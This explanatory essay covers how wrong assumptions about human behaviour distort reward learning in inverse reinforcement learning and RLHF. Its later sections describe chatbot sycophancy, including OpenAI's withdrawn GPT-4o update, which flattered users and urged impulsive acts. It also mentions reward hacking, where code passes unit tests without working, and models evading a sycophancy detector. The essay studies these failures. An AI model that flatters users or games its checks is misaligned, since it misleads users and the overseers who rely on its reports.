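Many inverse reinforcement learning programs instead use the *maximum causal entropy* model, which assumes that the person maximises their return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. It extends the rule for taxi routes to tasks that involve chance. Skalse and Abate defend it in their longer 2024 paper as a description of people who know they make mistakes. Such a person might take a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections, because missing a connection would lose them more time than the faster route saves.

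This model tolerates any error in the weight of the bonus, but no other error if the learner has to rank all policies correctly. It also lacks the Boltzmann rule's wider tolerance, because someone who follows it may take a worse action most of the time. Suppose there are three routes to a destination and two of them share their first turn. If the separate route is better than each of the others by 0.3, drivers who follow the whole-route rule still take the shared turn 60% of the time, because it leads to two routes. A learner that applied the Boltzmann rule at each junction would infer that the shared turn was better, and would therefore get the optimal route wrong.

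A learner that assumes people act optimally cannot tolerate any error in that assumption. It treats every action it sees as a best action, so it builds any departure from optimal behaviour into the reward function it infers. Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour wouldn't reveal how they rank policies other than the one they follow.

### A hundredth off in the discount factor

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, call this somewhat surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor more or less arbitrarily and can struggle to work out afterwards which one a person used.

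The 2023 theorem showed only that the learned reward might not have exactly the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate added that the policies would presumably be similar if the two discount factors were nearly equal. A year later, they proved that this is not guaranteed. However close the two factors are, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, so the learned reward may be no closer to the truth than a reward function that gives every policy the same value.

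The reason is potential shaping. Choose a number Φ(s), called the *potential*, for each state, and change the reward for every move from s to s′:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Arriving in a state adds γΦ to the reward, and leaving it on the next step subtracts Φ. Discounted by one step, the subtracted amount is also γΦ, so the two cancel. Over a whole course of behaviour, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same whatever the robot does. Behaviour therefore gives no information about Φ. But the terms cancel only when rewards are discounted by the same γ that appears in the formula.

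Skalse and Abate illustrate this with three states, where an agent can go from the first to the last directly or through the second. Suppose the household robot can drive straight from the hall to its dock, which is worth 1 to the owner, or go through the kitchen and collect crumbs. Driving to the kitchen is worth 0, and driving from there to the dock is worth 2. The owner's discount factor is 0.98, so the kitchen route is worth 1.96, and they choose it about 72% of the time. The learner knows the value of the direct route but assumes a discount factor of 0.99. All three reward functions below explain the owner's choices perfectly.

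| Hall to kitchen | Kitchen to dock | Kitchen route at 0.99 | Kitchen route at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 1.94 |
| 990 | −998.02 | 1.96 | 11.94 |
| −990 | 1,001.98 | 1.96 | −8.06 |

The second and third rows add shaping with a potential of 1,000 or −1,000 in the kitchen. The shaping cancels at a discount factor of 0.99, but at 0.98 it leaves a remainder of (0.99 − 0.98) × 1,000 = 10, which is far larger than any of the owner's actual rewards. With the third reward function and a discount factor of 0.98, the robot drives straight to the dock. Halving the gap between the discount factors would not help, because doubling the potential to 2,000 would leave the same remainder.

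A robot that kept using 0.99 would choose the kitchen with any of the three. In general, if the learner assumes the Boltzmann rule and the robot plans with the same wrong discount factor in the same environment, the two errors cancel and the robot does what the person does most often. Correcting the discount factor later could therefore make the robot worse. But if the owner's discount factor of 0.98 reflects impatience they would rather not have, the robot will copy that too.

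### A slightly different floor

Errors in the assumed transition dynamics cause the same problem through redistribution. Suppose the robot's wheels grip the floor 90% of the time. For any owner, we can imagine a second with the same reward function, except that on a certain move the second owner gets an extra 100 whenever the wheels grip and loses 900 whenever they spin. These changes average 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0, so the two owners behave identically. If the wheels gripped 91% of the time, the changes would average 10, and the owners might want different things. A learner that believes the grip is 91% infers the same reward function for both, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

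Skalse and Abate prove that no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5 if the assumed dynamics are wrong, even if the error is tiny and affects only one action in one state. They give a more natural example on a grid whose opposite edges join up. On a slippery floor, an attempt to move right sends the agent right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. These two reward functions, which depend only on how the agent actually moves, fit their description:

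| Actual move | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery floor, trying to move right earns an average of 1 under both reward functions, and trying to move left earns −1, so a person steering the agent would behave the same way in either case. On a dry floor, where every attempt succeeds, the agent would go right under the first reward function and left under the second.

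Redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the state and the action. This restriction does not solve the problem, because the designer can still shape the reward by averaging Φ(s′) over the outcomes, and that average depends on the dynamics.

### Small changes in behaviour

The broadest negative result covers all *continuous* human models, in which a slight change in the reward function causes only a slight change in behaviour. The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models are both continuous. Skalse and Abate show that a model is robust to small changes in behaviour exactly when reward functions that rank policies very differently always produce noticeably different behaviour. They then prove that no continuous model meets this condition.

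An owner who values clean dishes 0.01 above an idle robot picks the dishes 50.25% of the time, and one who values them 0.01 below picks them 49.75% of the time. A shift of half a percentage point is enough to make one owner's choices match the other's, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and Abate don't find this case very worrying on its own, since few people's rewards will be so close to zero. Considering only reward functions above some minimum size doesn't solve the problem, because a large reward function can consist almost entirely of shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour, and the preferences it expresses can be just as weak.

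But people with such weak preferences have little to lose. STARC measures a loss as a share of what is at stake, so reversing the preferences of someone who barely cares counts as much as reversing those of someone who cares a great deal. The owner who slightly prefers clean dishes loses only 0.01 each time the robot stands idle. The theorem therefore gives us strong reason not to expect guarantees about rankings, but weaker reason to expect large losses.

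A designer can also avoid the theorem by setting a minimum and a maximum on the size of the part of the reward that affects behaviour, which is what remains after removing shaping and redistribution. Within those limits, a small enough change in the person's behaviour can change the inferred ranking only slightly. The maximum rules out nearly certain choices, which fit many different reward functions.

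*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) finds the same limit in a different problem. An observer watches someone learn which of several slot machines pays best, and infers their current beliefs about the payouts from the probabilities of their choices. The observer knows the person's method only roughly. As long as the person still tries several machines, the error in the inferred beliefs depends on how far their method differs from the assumed one and on how accurately the observer knows the probabilities. Once the person plays one machine almost exclusively, a tiny error in a probability can cause a huge error in an inferred belief. Petriconi and colleagues therefore measure the error only over rounds in which the person picks a machine other than their favourite and both machines still have a reasonable chance of being picked.

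### Why both theorems are true

Hong and colleagues' stability theorem implies that the error in the learned reward shrinks to zero as the error in the discount factor does. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result because the two theorems concern different sets of candidate reward functions.

In the kitchen example, the owner's choices depend on the two unknown rewards only through their discounted sum. If the designer knows that the drive to the kitchen is worth 0, only the first row of the table is left, and the learner estimates the other reward at 1.98 instead of 2. The stability theorem then applies and bounds the error at about 0.02, almost exactly the learner's actual error.

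If both rewards are unknown, the learner can raise one and lower the other without changing its predictions. The log-likelihood then has zero curvature in that direction, so the stability theorem gives no guarantee. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states the general principle that the directions with zero curvature come from potential shaping and from rewards in situations the person can't reach, and that no amount of data can determine the reward along them.

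Hong and colleagues assume there are no such directions, and their gridworlds had only one unknown. Skalse and Abate's theorems on the discount factor and the dynamics allow any reward function.

A short calculation shows what the two results have in common. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person has reward function R, discount factor γ* and state values V*, and the learner assumes γ̃. Then the reward function

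$$\hat R(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + (\gamma^* - \tilde\gamma)\,V^*(s')$$

explains the person's behaviour perfectly, because the added term makes up exactly for the wrong discounting. So at least one candidate has an error proportional to the error in the discount factor. For a robot whose state values never exceed 10, a discount factor that is off by 0.01 changes each reward by at most 0.1. In an endless task with rewards of up to 1, state values can reach 50 at a discount factor of 0.98, and the change can be as large as 0.5, though any part of it that is the same for every state does no harm.

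The pessimistic theorem holds because every shaped version of this reward function fits equally well, and some versions are very far from the true reward function. In practice, the outcome depends on which version the learner chooses.

### Which reward functions should count?

Few owners would have a reward function that values a drive to the kitchen at −990 and the drive onwards at 1,002. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their definition covers the worst case, and that a learner might still do well for most reward functions. They also describe a less strict version of the definition. Suppose there is a 95% probability that the person's reward function belongs to a set of likely reward functions, such as the simple ones, and that the learner picks a reward function from that set whenever it can. If the human model is robust within the set, the learner succeeds with at least 95% probability.

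An unbounded set of reward functions also makes it hard to plan for the worst case. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives a simple example in which every policy has unlimited worst-case loss over the reward functions that fit the demonstrations. A cautious designer then has no basis for choosing between policies. Limiting the size of the rewards makes the comparison possible.

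But a strongly shaped reward function can also arise without anyone constructing it. A learner that mistakes regret for partial return finds the advantage function, which is the true reward shaped with the state values as the potential and averaged over outcomes. In the earlier example, the robot using this function kept pushing against a bookcase. Turning towards the detour and staying put never happened in the old room, so the person's behaviour did not constrain the reward for it.

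Restricting the set of candidate reward functions can remove these problems. In an extreme case from their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate suppose that only one transition has any reward. The discount factor then doesn't affect which policy is best, so an error in it is harmless. The positive results largely carry over to smaller sets of reward functions.

A less drastic approach, used in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), is to specify in advance what the average reward in each state would be under some reference way of choosing actions. This rules out shaping, and the error in the learned reward then has an upper limit that depends on how accurately the learner has estimated the person's policy and the values of actions. The part of that limit that comes from the policy estimate grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so patient planners are still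 harder to learn from.

A restriction helps only if it is true of the person. Suppose the owner in the kitchen example dislikes having the robot in the kitchen, so the first drive is worth −0.5, but the designer has fixed its value at 0. The learner then estimates the second drive at 1.47 instead of 2. It still predicts this owner's choices perfectly, so the designer can't detect the error from those choices.

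Demonstrations in several environments can give the learner information about the reward that it would otherwise have to assume. Skalse and Abate show that the ambiguity left by the standard models is harmless while the learner stays in the environment where it learned, but that no standard model guarantees good behaviour under new dynamics, even if the model is correct. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the learner choose the environment for the person's next demonstration. The learner picks the one where a demonstration would reveal most about the parts of the reward it knows least about. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a limit on the weights.

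In one experiment, the researchers used ten randomly generated training environments and 100 demonstrations, then tested each method on 1,000 new environments. When the training environments were all quite different, the worst loss was 0.03 for the learner that chose its environments and 0.18 for one that saw a single environment. When some of the training environments were nearly redundant, these losses were 0.13 and 0.24. In another experiment, the learner often chose mazes in which the goals were out of reach. A person who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that they have no preference among the other squares.

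The simulated demonstrators in these experiments followed the assumed human model exactly. The paper extends its guarantees to demonstrators who deviate from the model, for example because the learner assumes the wrong noise level, but with an extra error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal. Varied environments should also help expose a wrong discount factor. The reward term that compensates for it depends on the state values, which change from one environment to another, so usually no single reward function would fit all the demonstrations.

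All these theorems about the discount factor assume that people discount at a constant rate per step. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting (steep at first, gentler later) describes people better. No constant discount factor is correct for a hyperbolic discounter. In 2024, they left open whether a learner that models hyperbolic discounting but gets its rate slightly wrong is just as fragile.

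## What do these errors do to language models trained on human ratings?

Developers train chatbots by the method that Christiano and colleagues used for the backflip, with written answers in place of video clips. They start with a language model that already writes fluently, and raters choose between two of its answers to the same prompt. A network called a *reward model* learns to score answers from these choices, again by the Bradley–Terry rule.

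### How the Bradley–Terry rule enters the training

A chatbot trained on the score alone could drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write x for the prompt, y for an answer, π₀ for the starting model and π for the trained one. Training looks for the π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

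where τ is the strength of the penalty. The best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, so the gap in reward is 1, and the starting model gives both answers equally often. With τ = 0.5, the trained model gives A about 7 times as often as B. With τ = 0.1, it gives A about 22,000 times as often. A mild preference among raters can become a fixed habit in the chatbot.

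*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, does without the reward model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, set out the derivation. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

$$r(x,A)-r(x,B) = \tau\log\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi_0(A\mid x)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi(B\mid x)}{\pi_0(B\mid x)}$$

Z(x) drops out because both answers have the same prompt. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry rule, the same human model as before, and adjusts π directly to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

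Treating a whole answer as one choice removes some of the problems with video clips, because partial return and regret agree about a single complete answer, and adding a constant to every score is harmless. But one choice now covers everything about a long text, so a rater who picks the more accurate answer may also be picking the longer and more polite one. The learner needs other comparisons to find out which of these qualities led to the choice.

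### What current systems learn from

Papers from 2026 still describe human comparisons as the standard source of feedback for language models. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, write that developers align language models through pairwise comparisons, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call RLHF the canonical approach. But Echenique and colleagues cite company reports from 2023 and 2024, which are poor evidence of how much the newest models depend on human comparisons.

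Comparisons are also only one part of the training signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines reward signals from many sources. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written principles (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. The article doesn't give the weight of each signal.

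For programming and formal proofs, a unit test or proof checker can supply the reward without a human model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, sharply distinguish such tasks from those where the reward comes from people's preferences. They also see a case for taking more supervision from explicit rules or AI judges, to avoid inheriting raters' biases. But AI judges may not avoid the problem entirely. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that their doubts about human ratings apply wherever developers treat human judgements as the ground truth, including in constitutional AI, where a model judges answers by written principles. Errors in the human model therefore matter most for qualities that no program can check, such as tact or the soundness of personal advice.

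### A mild majority and a strongly affected minority

The Bradley–Terry rule describes one person with one reward function, but developers pool answers from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a company that trains an assistant for college applicants on ratings from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The assistant has to learn whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students.

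Suppose the mention is a slight waste of time for 80% of raters, worth −1 to them, and is worth 10 to the other 20%. On average it is worth 1.2, so the assistant should include it. If every rater follows the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, the share of choices in favour of the mention is

$$0.8 \times \text{logistic}(-1) + 0.2 \times \text{logistic}(10) \approx 0.215 + 0.200 = 0.415$$

The learner infers that the mention is worth −0.34 and trains the assistant to leave it out. Even if the grant were worth 1,000 to the low-income students, the share would still be 41.5%, because they make only 20% of the choices. Every rater here is Boltzmann-rational, so the error comes from treating them as one person. Shirali and colleagues prove that no single Bradley–Terry model can in general represent such a mixture.

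Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the learned reward ranks answers by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the *Borda count*. This ranking matches the ranking by average value if raters' deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every answer. Differences in taste often roughly meet this condition, but the Pell Grant example doesn't, because one group values one answer very differently from the average.

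Another worry from voting theory is that raters who understand the rule can gain by misreporting what they like. A partial defence, also from voting theory, is that the Borda count gives little extra weight to extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be quite dangerous.

The ranking depends on which answers are in the data, as it does with the near copies that Procaccia and colleagues studied. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three answers.

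| Answer | Value to type A | Value to type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If answer 3 makes up 2% of the answers in the data, DPO favors answer 2, which has the highest average. If it makes up 4%, DPO favors answer 1, even though people's tastes are the same. This happens even with unlimited data.

In another example, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average value, but DPO favours medium ones because they win 50.3% of comparisons with either. A strong penalty would nearly cancel the effect of this small margin, but with a weak penalty, the model could still learn to give everyone medium summaries.

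Siththaranjan and colleagues found a related problem in real data. In a public set of chatbot comparisons, raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the combined data did not label each pair with the standard used. The researchers trained reward models on each half separately and on both together, then tested them on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

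| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

They also trained models that give each answer a spread of possible scores instead of one number. A wide spread suggests that raters applied different standards. When they judged answers by the bottom of the spread, one of these models preferred the harmful answer only 13.4% of the time, and its agreement on helpfulness was 66.2%.

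### What pooled comparisons can reveal

A better algorithm can't solve the Pell Grant problem with the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average value can be lost as a result. They assume that each rater follows the Bradley–Terry rule, with values between 0 and 1 and a sharpness of β. An alignment method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. With one comparison per rater, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. At β = 10, where a rater almost never picks a worthless answer over a perfect one, no method can guarantee more than a fifth of the best achievable average value. RLHF and DPO have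 a distortion of at least about β, so they can guarantee at most about a tenth.

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) describe three possible causes of an even split between two answers. Half the raters may firmly prefer each answer, every rater may be wavering, or most may see no difference and resent having to choose. Anonymous two-way comparisons show only how often raters chose each answer. Asking the same person twice separates firm disagreement from wavering, and letting people abstain shows how many have no preference. So far, they have tested this only on synthetic data built to match their theory.

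Echenique and colleagues propose recording how long raters take to choose. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of choice in psychology, evidence for one option or the other builds up noisily until it crosses a threshold. A stronger preference makes it build up faster, so the person answers sooner. If we ignore the times, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry rule. If we include them, the low-income students' quick answers would show that the grant matters a great deal to them. Echenique and colleagues prove that their method converges on the average preference even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. The method worked on synthetic data and on an experiment in which people chose between payments at different times. The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold, and the basic model leaves out the time people spend taking in the options, which could be most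 of the response time when they compare two long answers.

All of these results assume that each rater has a preference to report, which Ghafouri and colleagues doubt is always true. Political scientists found in the 1960s that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same question months apart, and psychologists have shown that people choose differently when the same outcome is described as a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate". When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets of chatbot ratings, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would also flip some close votes, but they found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions.

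### Preferences that run in circles

A group of raters can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi note that this happens when different qualities decide different comparisons. It can also happen when each rater is consistent, for example if one ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the Bradley–Terry learner has to get at least one of the comparisons wrong.

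Suppose developers compare each pair equally often and get the results below. The best-fitting scores are about 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% |
| B over C | 60% | 40% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

The learner has two of the three majorities backwards. A chatbot trained on these scores with a weak penalty will nearly always answer A, although 60% of raters prefer C.

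Munos and colleagues proposed *Nash learning from human feedback*, which replaces the single score with an estimate of how often each answer beats each other answer. The method then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Finding it amounts to solving a game in which two players each choose a policy and the one whose answer raters prefer wins. In this example, the solution is to answer C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth of the time each. Against that mixture, B faces A one-sixth of the time and wins 10% of those comparisons, faces C two-thirds of the time and wins 60%, and faces itself one-sixth of the time, which counts as winning half. Overall, B wins exactly half of its comparisons, as do A and C.

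Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of about β/2, the lowest any method can guarantee. This guarantee assumes that each rater follows the Bradley–Terry rule, even though the definition of the policy doesn't use it. Nash learning doesn't help in the Pell Grant example, because with only two answers it picks the one raters prefer more than half the time, which is the one without the grant.

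### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to endorse what the user seems to believe even when it is false. Shapira and colleagues trace how training can increase it. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so if answers that agree with the user are over-represented among them, the model will agree more often.

Suppose a starting model agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing answers score 1 point more than corrections. After training, the model agrees 54% of the time if τ = 1 and 76% of the time if τ = 0.5. If the starting model agrees only once in 1,000 times, training with τ = 1 raises that to about 3 in 1,000, so high accuracy before training is good protection.

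The higher score for agreement comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues pair agreeing answers with corrections and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in each pair. If the Bradley–Terry rule fits the raters, the learned reward favours agreement exactly when this average is positive. Raters can choose agreement most of the time without making the average positive. For example, if 90% of agreeing answers each win 60% of their comparisons and the other 10% are so absurd that they each win 1%, raters choose agreement 54% of the time. But the average log-odds are −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

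When the Bradley–Terry rule doesn't fit raters' choices, the learned reward can even favour the opposite kind of answer from the one raters favour on average. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing answers, a and b, and two corrections, c and d. Raters' preferences form a circle: they prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time. The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting reward favours correction by 0.07. The misfit helps in this case, but if a and b were the corrections instead, raters would lean towards the truth and the reward would favour flattery.

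Shapira and colleagues also prove that a lean persists despite the misfit if it exceeds the model's average prediction error divided by δ(1 − δ), where every choice has a probability of at least δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points, the lean must exceed 0.22 if δ is 0.1 and about 2 if δ is 0.01. The guarantee is therefore weaker when some choices are nearly certain, as with the dishes and the floor.

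To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then had a different chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the chatbot more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. The reward models were small compared with those in commercial use. The researchers also used different instructions to produce the two groups of answers, so some of the gap in scores may reflect a more encouraging style in the agreeing answers.

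Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they hold the same false belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the second reason makes ratings especially unreliable when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, but they haven't tested this. Whichever reason applies, the Bradley–Terry rule may predict the raters' choices perfectly. The mistake is to assume that people who want the truth will choose it. Steinhardt and Evans warned that good predictions can hide this kind of error.

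Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to training that stops sycophancy from growing. It subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for answers that endorse a false belief. In the example above, a 1-point penalty keeps the model at 30%. The method needs a reliable detector of both agreement and falsehood, and a chatbot trained against a poor detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

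### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

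In its first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account of 2 May is more complicated. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI writes that such feedback can favour agreeable answers and that it probably amplified the shift. But it also describes causes that have nothing to do with what users like:

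- The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when tested alone.
- Together, the company believes, they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.
- In some cases the model's memory of a user made the effect worse, though the company has no evidence that it does so broadly.
- No test before the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, and the company released it anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

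OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change that signal caused. The case tests the broader assumption that people approve of what serves them, rather than the Bradley–Terry rule, because thumbs ratings aren't pairwise comparisons. OpenAI relied on that assumption both when it trained the model on users' approval and when it used their approval to decide whether to release it, so a bias towards agreement would have raised the score both times.

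### The case for human ratings

Chatbots trained on human ratings are still useful to many people. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. Popularity is weak evidence of good advice, because the people who tried the sycophantic version liked it too. The comparisons raters usually make are better evidence. When one answer is plainly wrong or useless, most raters notice, whatever their tastes, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the usual assumptions are reasonable in such cases. Even on the misleading prompts that Shapira and colleagues chose, the truthful answer got the higher reward more often than not.

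The penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits the damage, because a chatbot that stays close to a sensible model can't become very strange. But it protects less against disagreement among raters than one might expect. Gölz and colleagues compared each method with the best policy that stays within the same distance of the starting model. They found that the distortion of RLHF and DPO can then grow exponentially with β, and that it has no upper bound for some ways of choosing the pairs. The limit on distance stops the chatbot from moving all the way to any one answer, so the learned scores also have to be right about which of the less popular answers to keep.

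Nash learning keeps its guarantee of about β/2 under the same limit, no matter how developers choose the pairs. According to Shirali and colleagues, *identity preference optimisation*, a relative of DPO, aims directly at an answer's average win rate. It therefore doesn't need the win rates to fit a single set of scores, but it still has the other faults of the Borda count.

### A wrong human model or an over-optimised score?

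Some of the harm people attribute to human feedback would occur even if the human model were perfect. A reward model trained on limited data will overrate some unusual answers by accident, and training will push the chatbot towards those answers. Raheja and Pochhi describe how this *over-optimisation* typically unfolds: as the chatbot moves away from its starting point, the learned score keeps rising, while the true quality of the answers rises and then falls. More comparisons would make the score more accurate, and a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting point would stop the training nearer the peak in quality.

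Neither measure corrects a wrong human model. In the Pell Grant example, the learner already has unlimited comparisons, and the assistant gets worse from the first step of training. Likewise, Shapira and colleagues prove that even very weak optimisation increases sycophancy if the learned reward favours agreement on average. In the example where the starting model agreed 30% of the time, a penalty of τ = 4 would still let agreement rise to 35%.

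In practice the two problems make each other worse, because optimising harder increases the effect of any error in the score. Raheja and Pochhi attribute trained chatbots' tendency to write too much to both a reward model biased towards length and too weak a penalty.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) identify a fault that belongs to neither group. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, and they prove that for neural networks a nearly minimal loss doesn't guarantee that the model ranks answers correctly. Their proof uses two answers so similar that no network in the class they study can give them noticeably different scores. A network that scores both the same has almost the lowest possible loss, although it hasn't learned which one people prefer. Mistakes between near-synonyms probably do little harm, but in their experiments DPO did better when it was modified to require a larger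 score gap between answers that differ more in meaning.

Training on automatically checked tasks doesn't need a human model, but over-optimisation is still a problem. A chatbot rewarded for passing unit tests can learn to write code that passes them and does nothing else properly. Shapira and colleagues would class that as a mistake in specifying the reward, and the fix is to write better tests.

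## Can the human model be learned, or feedback be made to fit it?

So far, designers have written down the human model before seeing any data. They could instead try to learn it by having a program infer both what people want and how they act to get it. Other researchers keep the model and change how people give feedback. Others accept that feedback leaves several reward functions possible and look for actions that would do little harm under any of them.

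### Opposite wishes, same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it is impossible to learn both a person's reward function and the human model from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner is a human model that covers all the person's skills and biases. A pair explains the person if p(R) is the policy the person follows.

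Suppose an owner always steers the household robot round the rug. Let R be the original reward function, which gives the detour a value of 4 and the straight route a value of 2. Three very different pairs of human model and reward function explain the owner's behaviour equally well.

| Planner | Reward function | What a robot maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: does whatever earns most | R | Take the detour |
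| Perverse: does whatever earns least | −R | Drive around on the rug and never dock |
| Ignores the reward: takes the detour regardless | 0 everywhere | Anything |

Under −R, the detour is worth −4 and the straight route −2, so someone who tries to earn as little reward as possible takes the detour. Every other reward function also fits the owner's behavior, because we can always define a planner that ignores the reward function and returns the owner's policy.

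Observing a person in more environments can reduce the ambiguity that comes from potential shaping, but it can't distinguish a rational planner with reward R from a perverse planner with reward −R, because they act identically in every environment. Even a learner that knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, can't tell the two apart. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) concerns a related problem, whether a user's hidden bias is identifiable. Intervening can distinguish two planners only if they would respond differently to the intervention.

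A robot that only copies its owner can avoid these problems, but it also copies the owner's mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Abbeel and Ng's 2004 result that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, a robot can imitate an expert by matching the average amount of each feature the expert collects, without identifying the weights.

A robot also cannot protect itself by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show this. If every reward function is possible, then whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible.

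### Does simplicity settle it?

The perverse planner looks contrived, and scientists usually reject contrived explanations in favour of simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that explains the person also generates their policy, since a program can just apply p to R. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
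2. Take that shortest program and add an instruction to ignore the reward. This gives the third pair in the table, which is therefore among the shortest.
3. Take any pair, reverse the planner and put a minus sign in front of the reward. These are two small edits, so (−p, −R) is about as short as (p, R).

The steps assume a programming language that can express these edits briefly. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't change the conclusion. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't change it either, because one could ignore the reward in some situations and assume that in the others the person wants to do exactly what they do.

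Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a pair most people would find reasonable takes much longer to describe than the pairs that ignore the reward. The description would have to include, for example, how far an irrelevant number moves the price a person will pay (the *anchoring bias*), and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and even one person's view changes from day to day.

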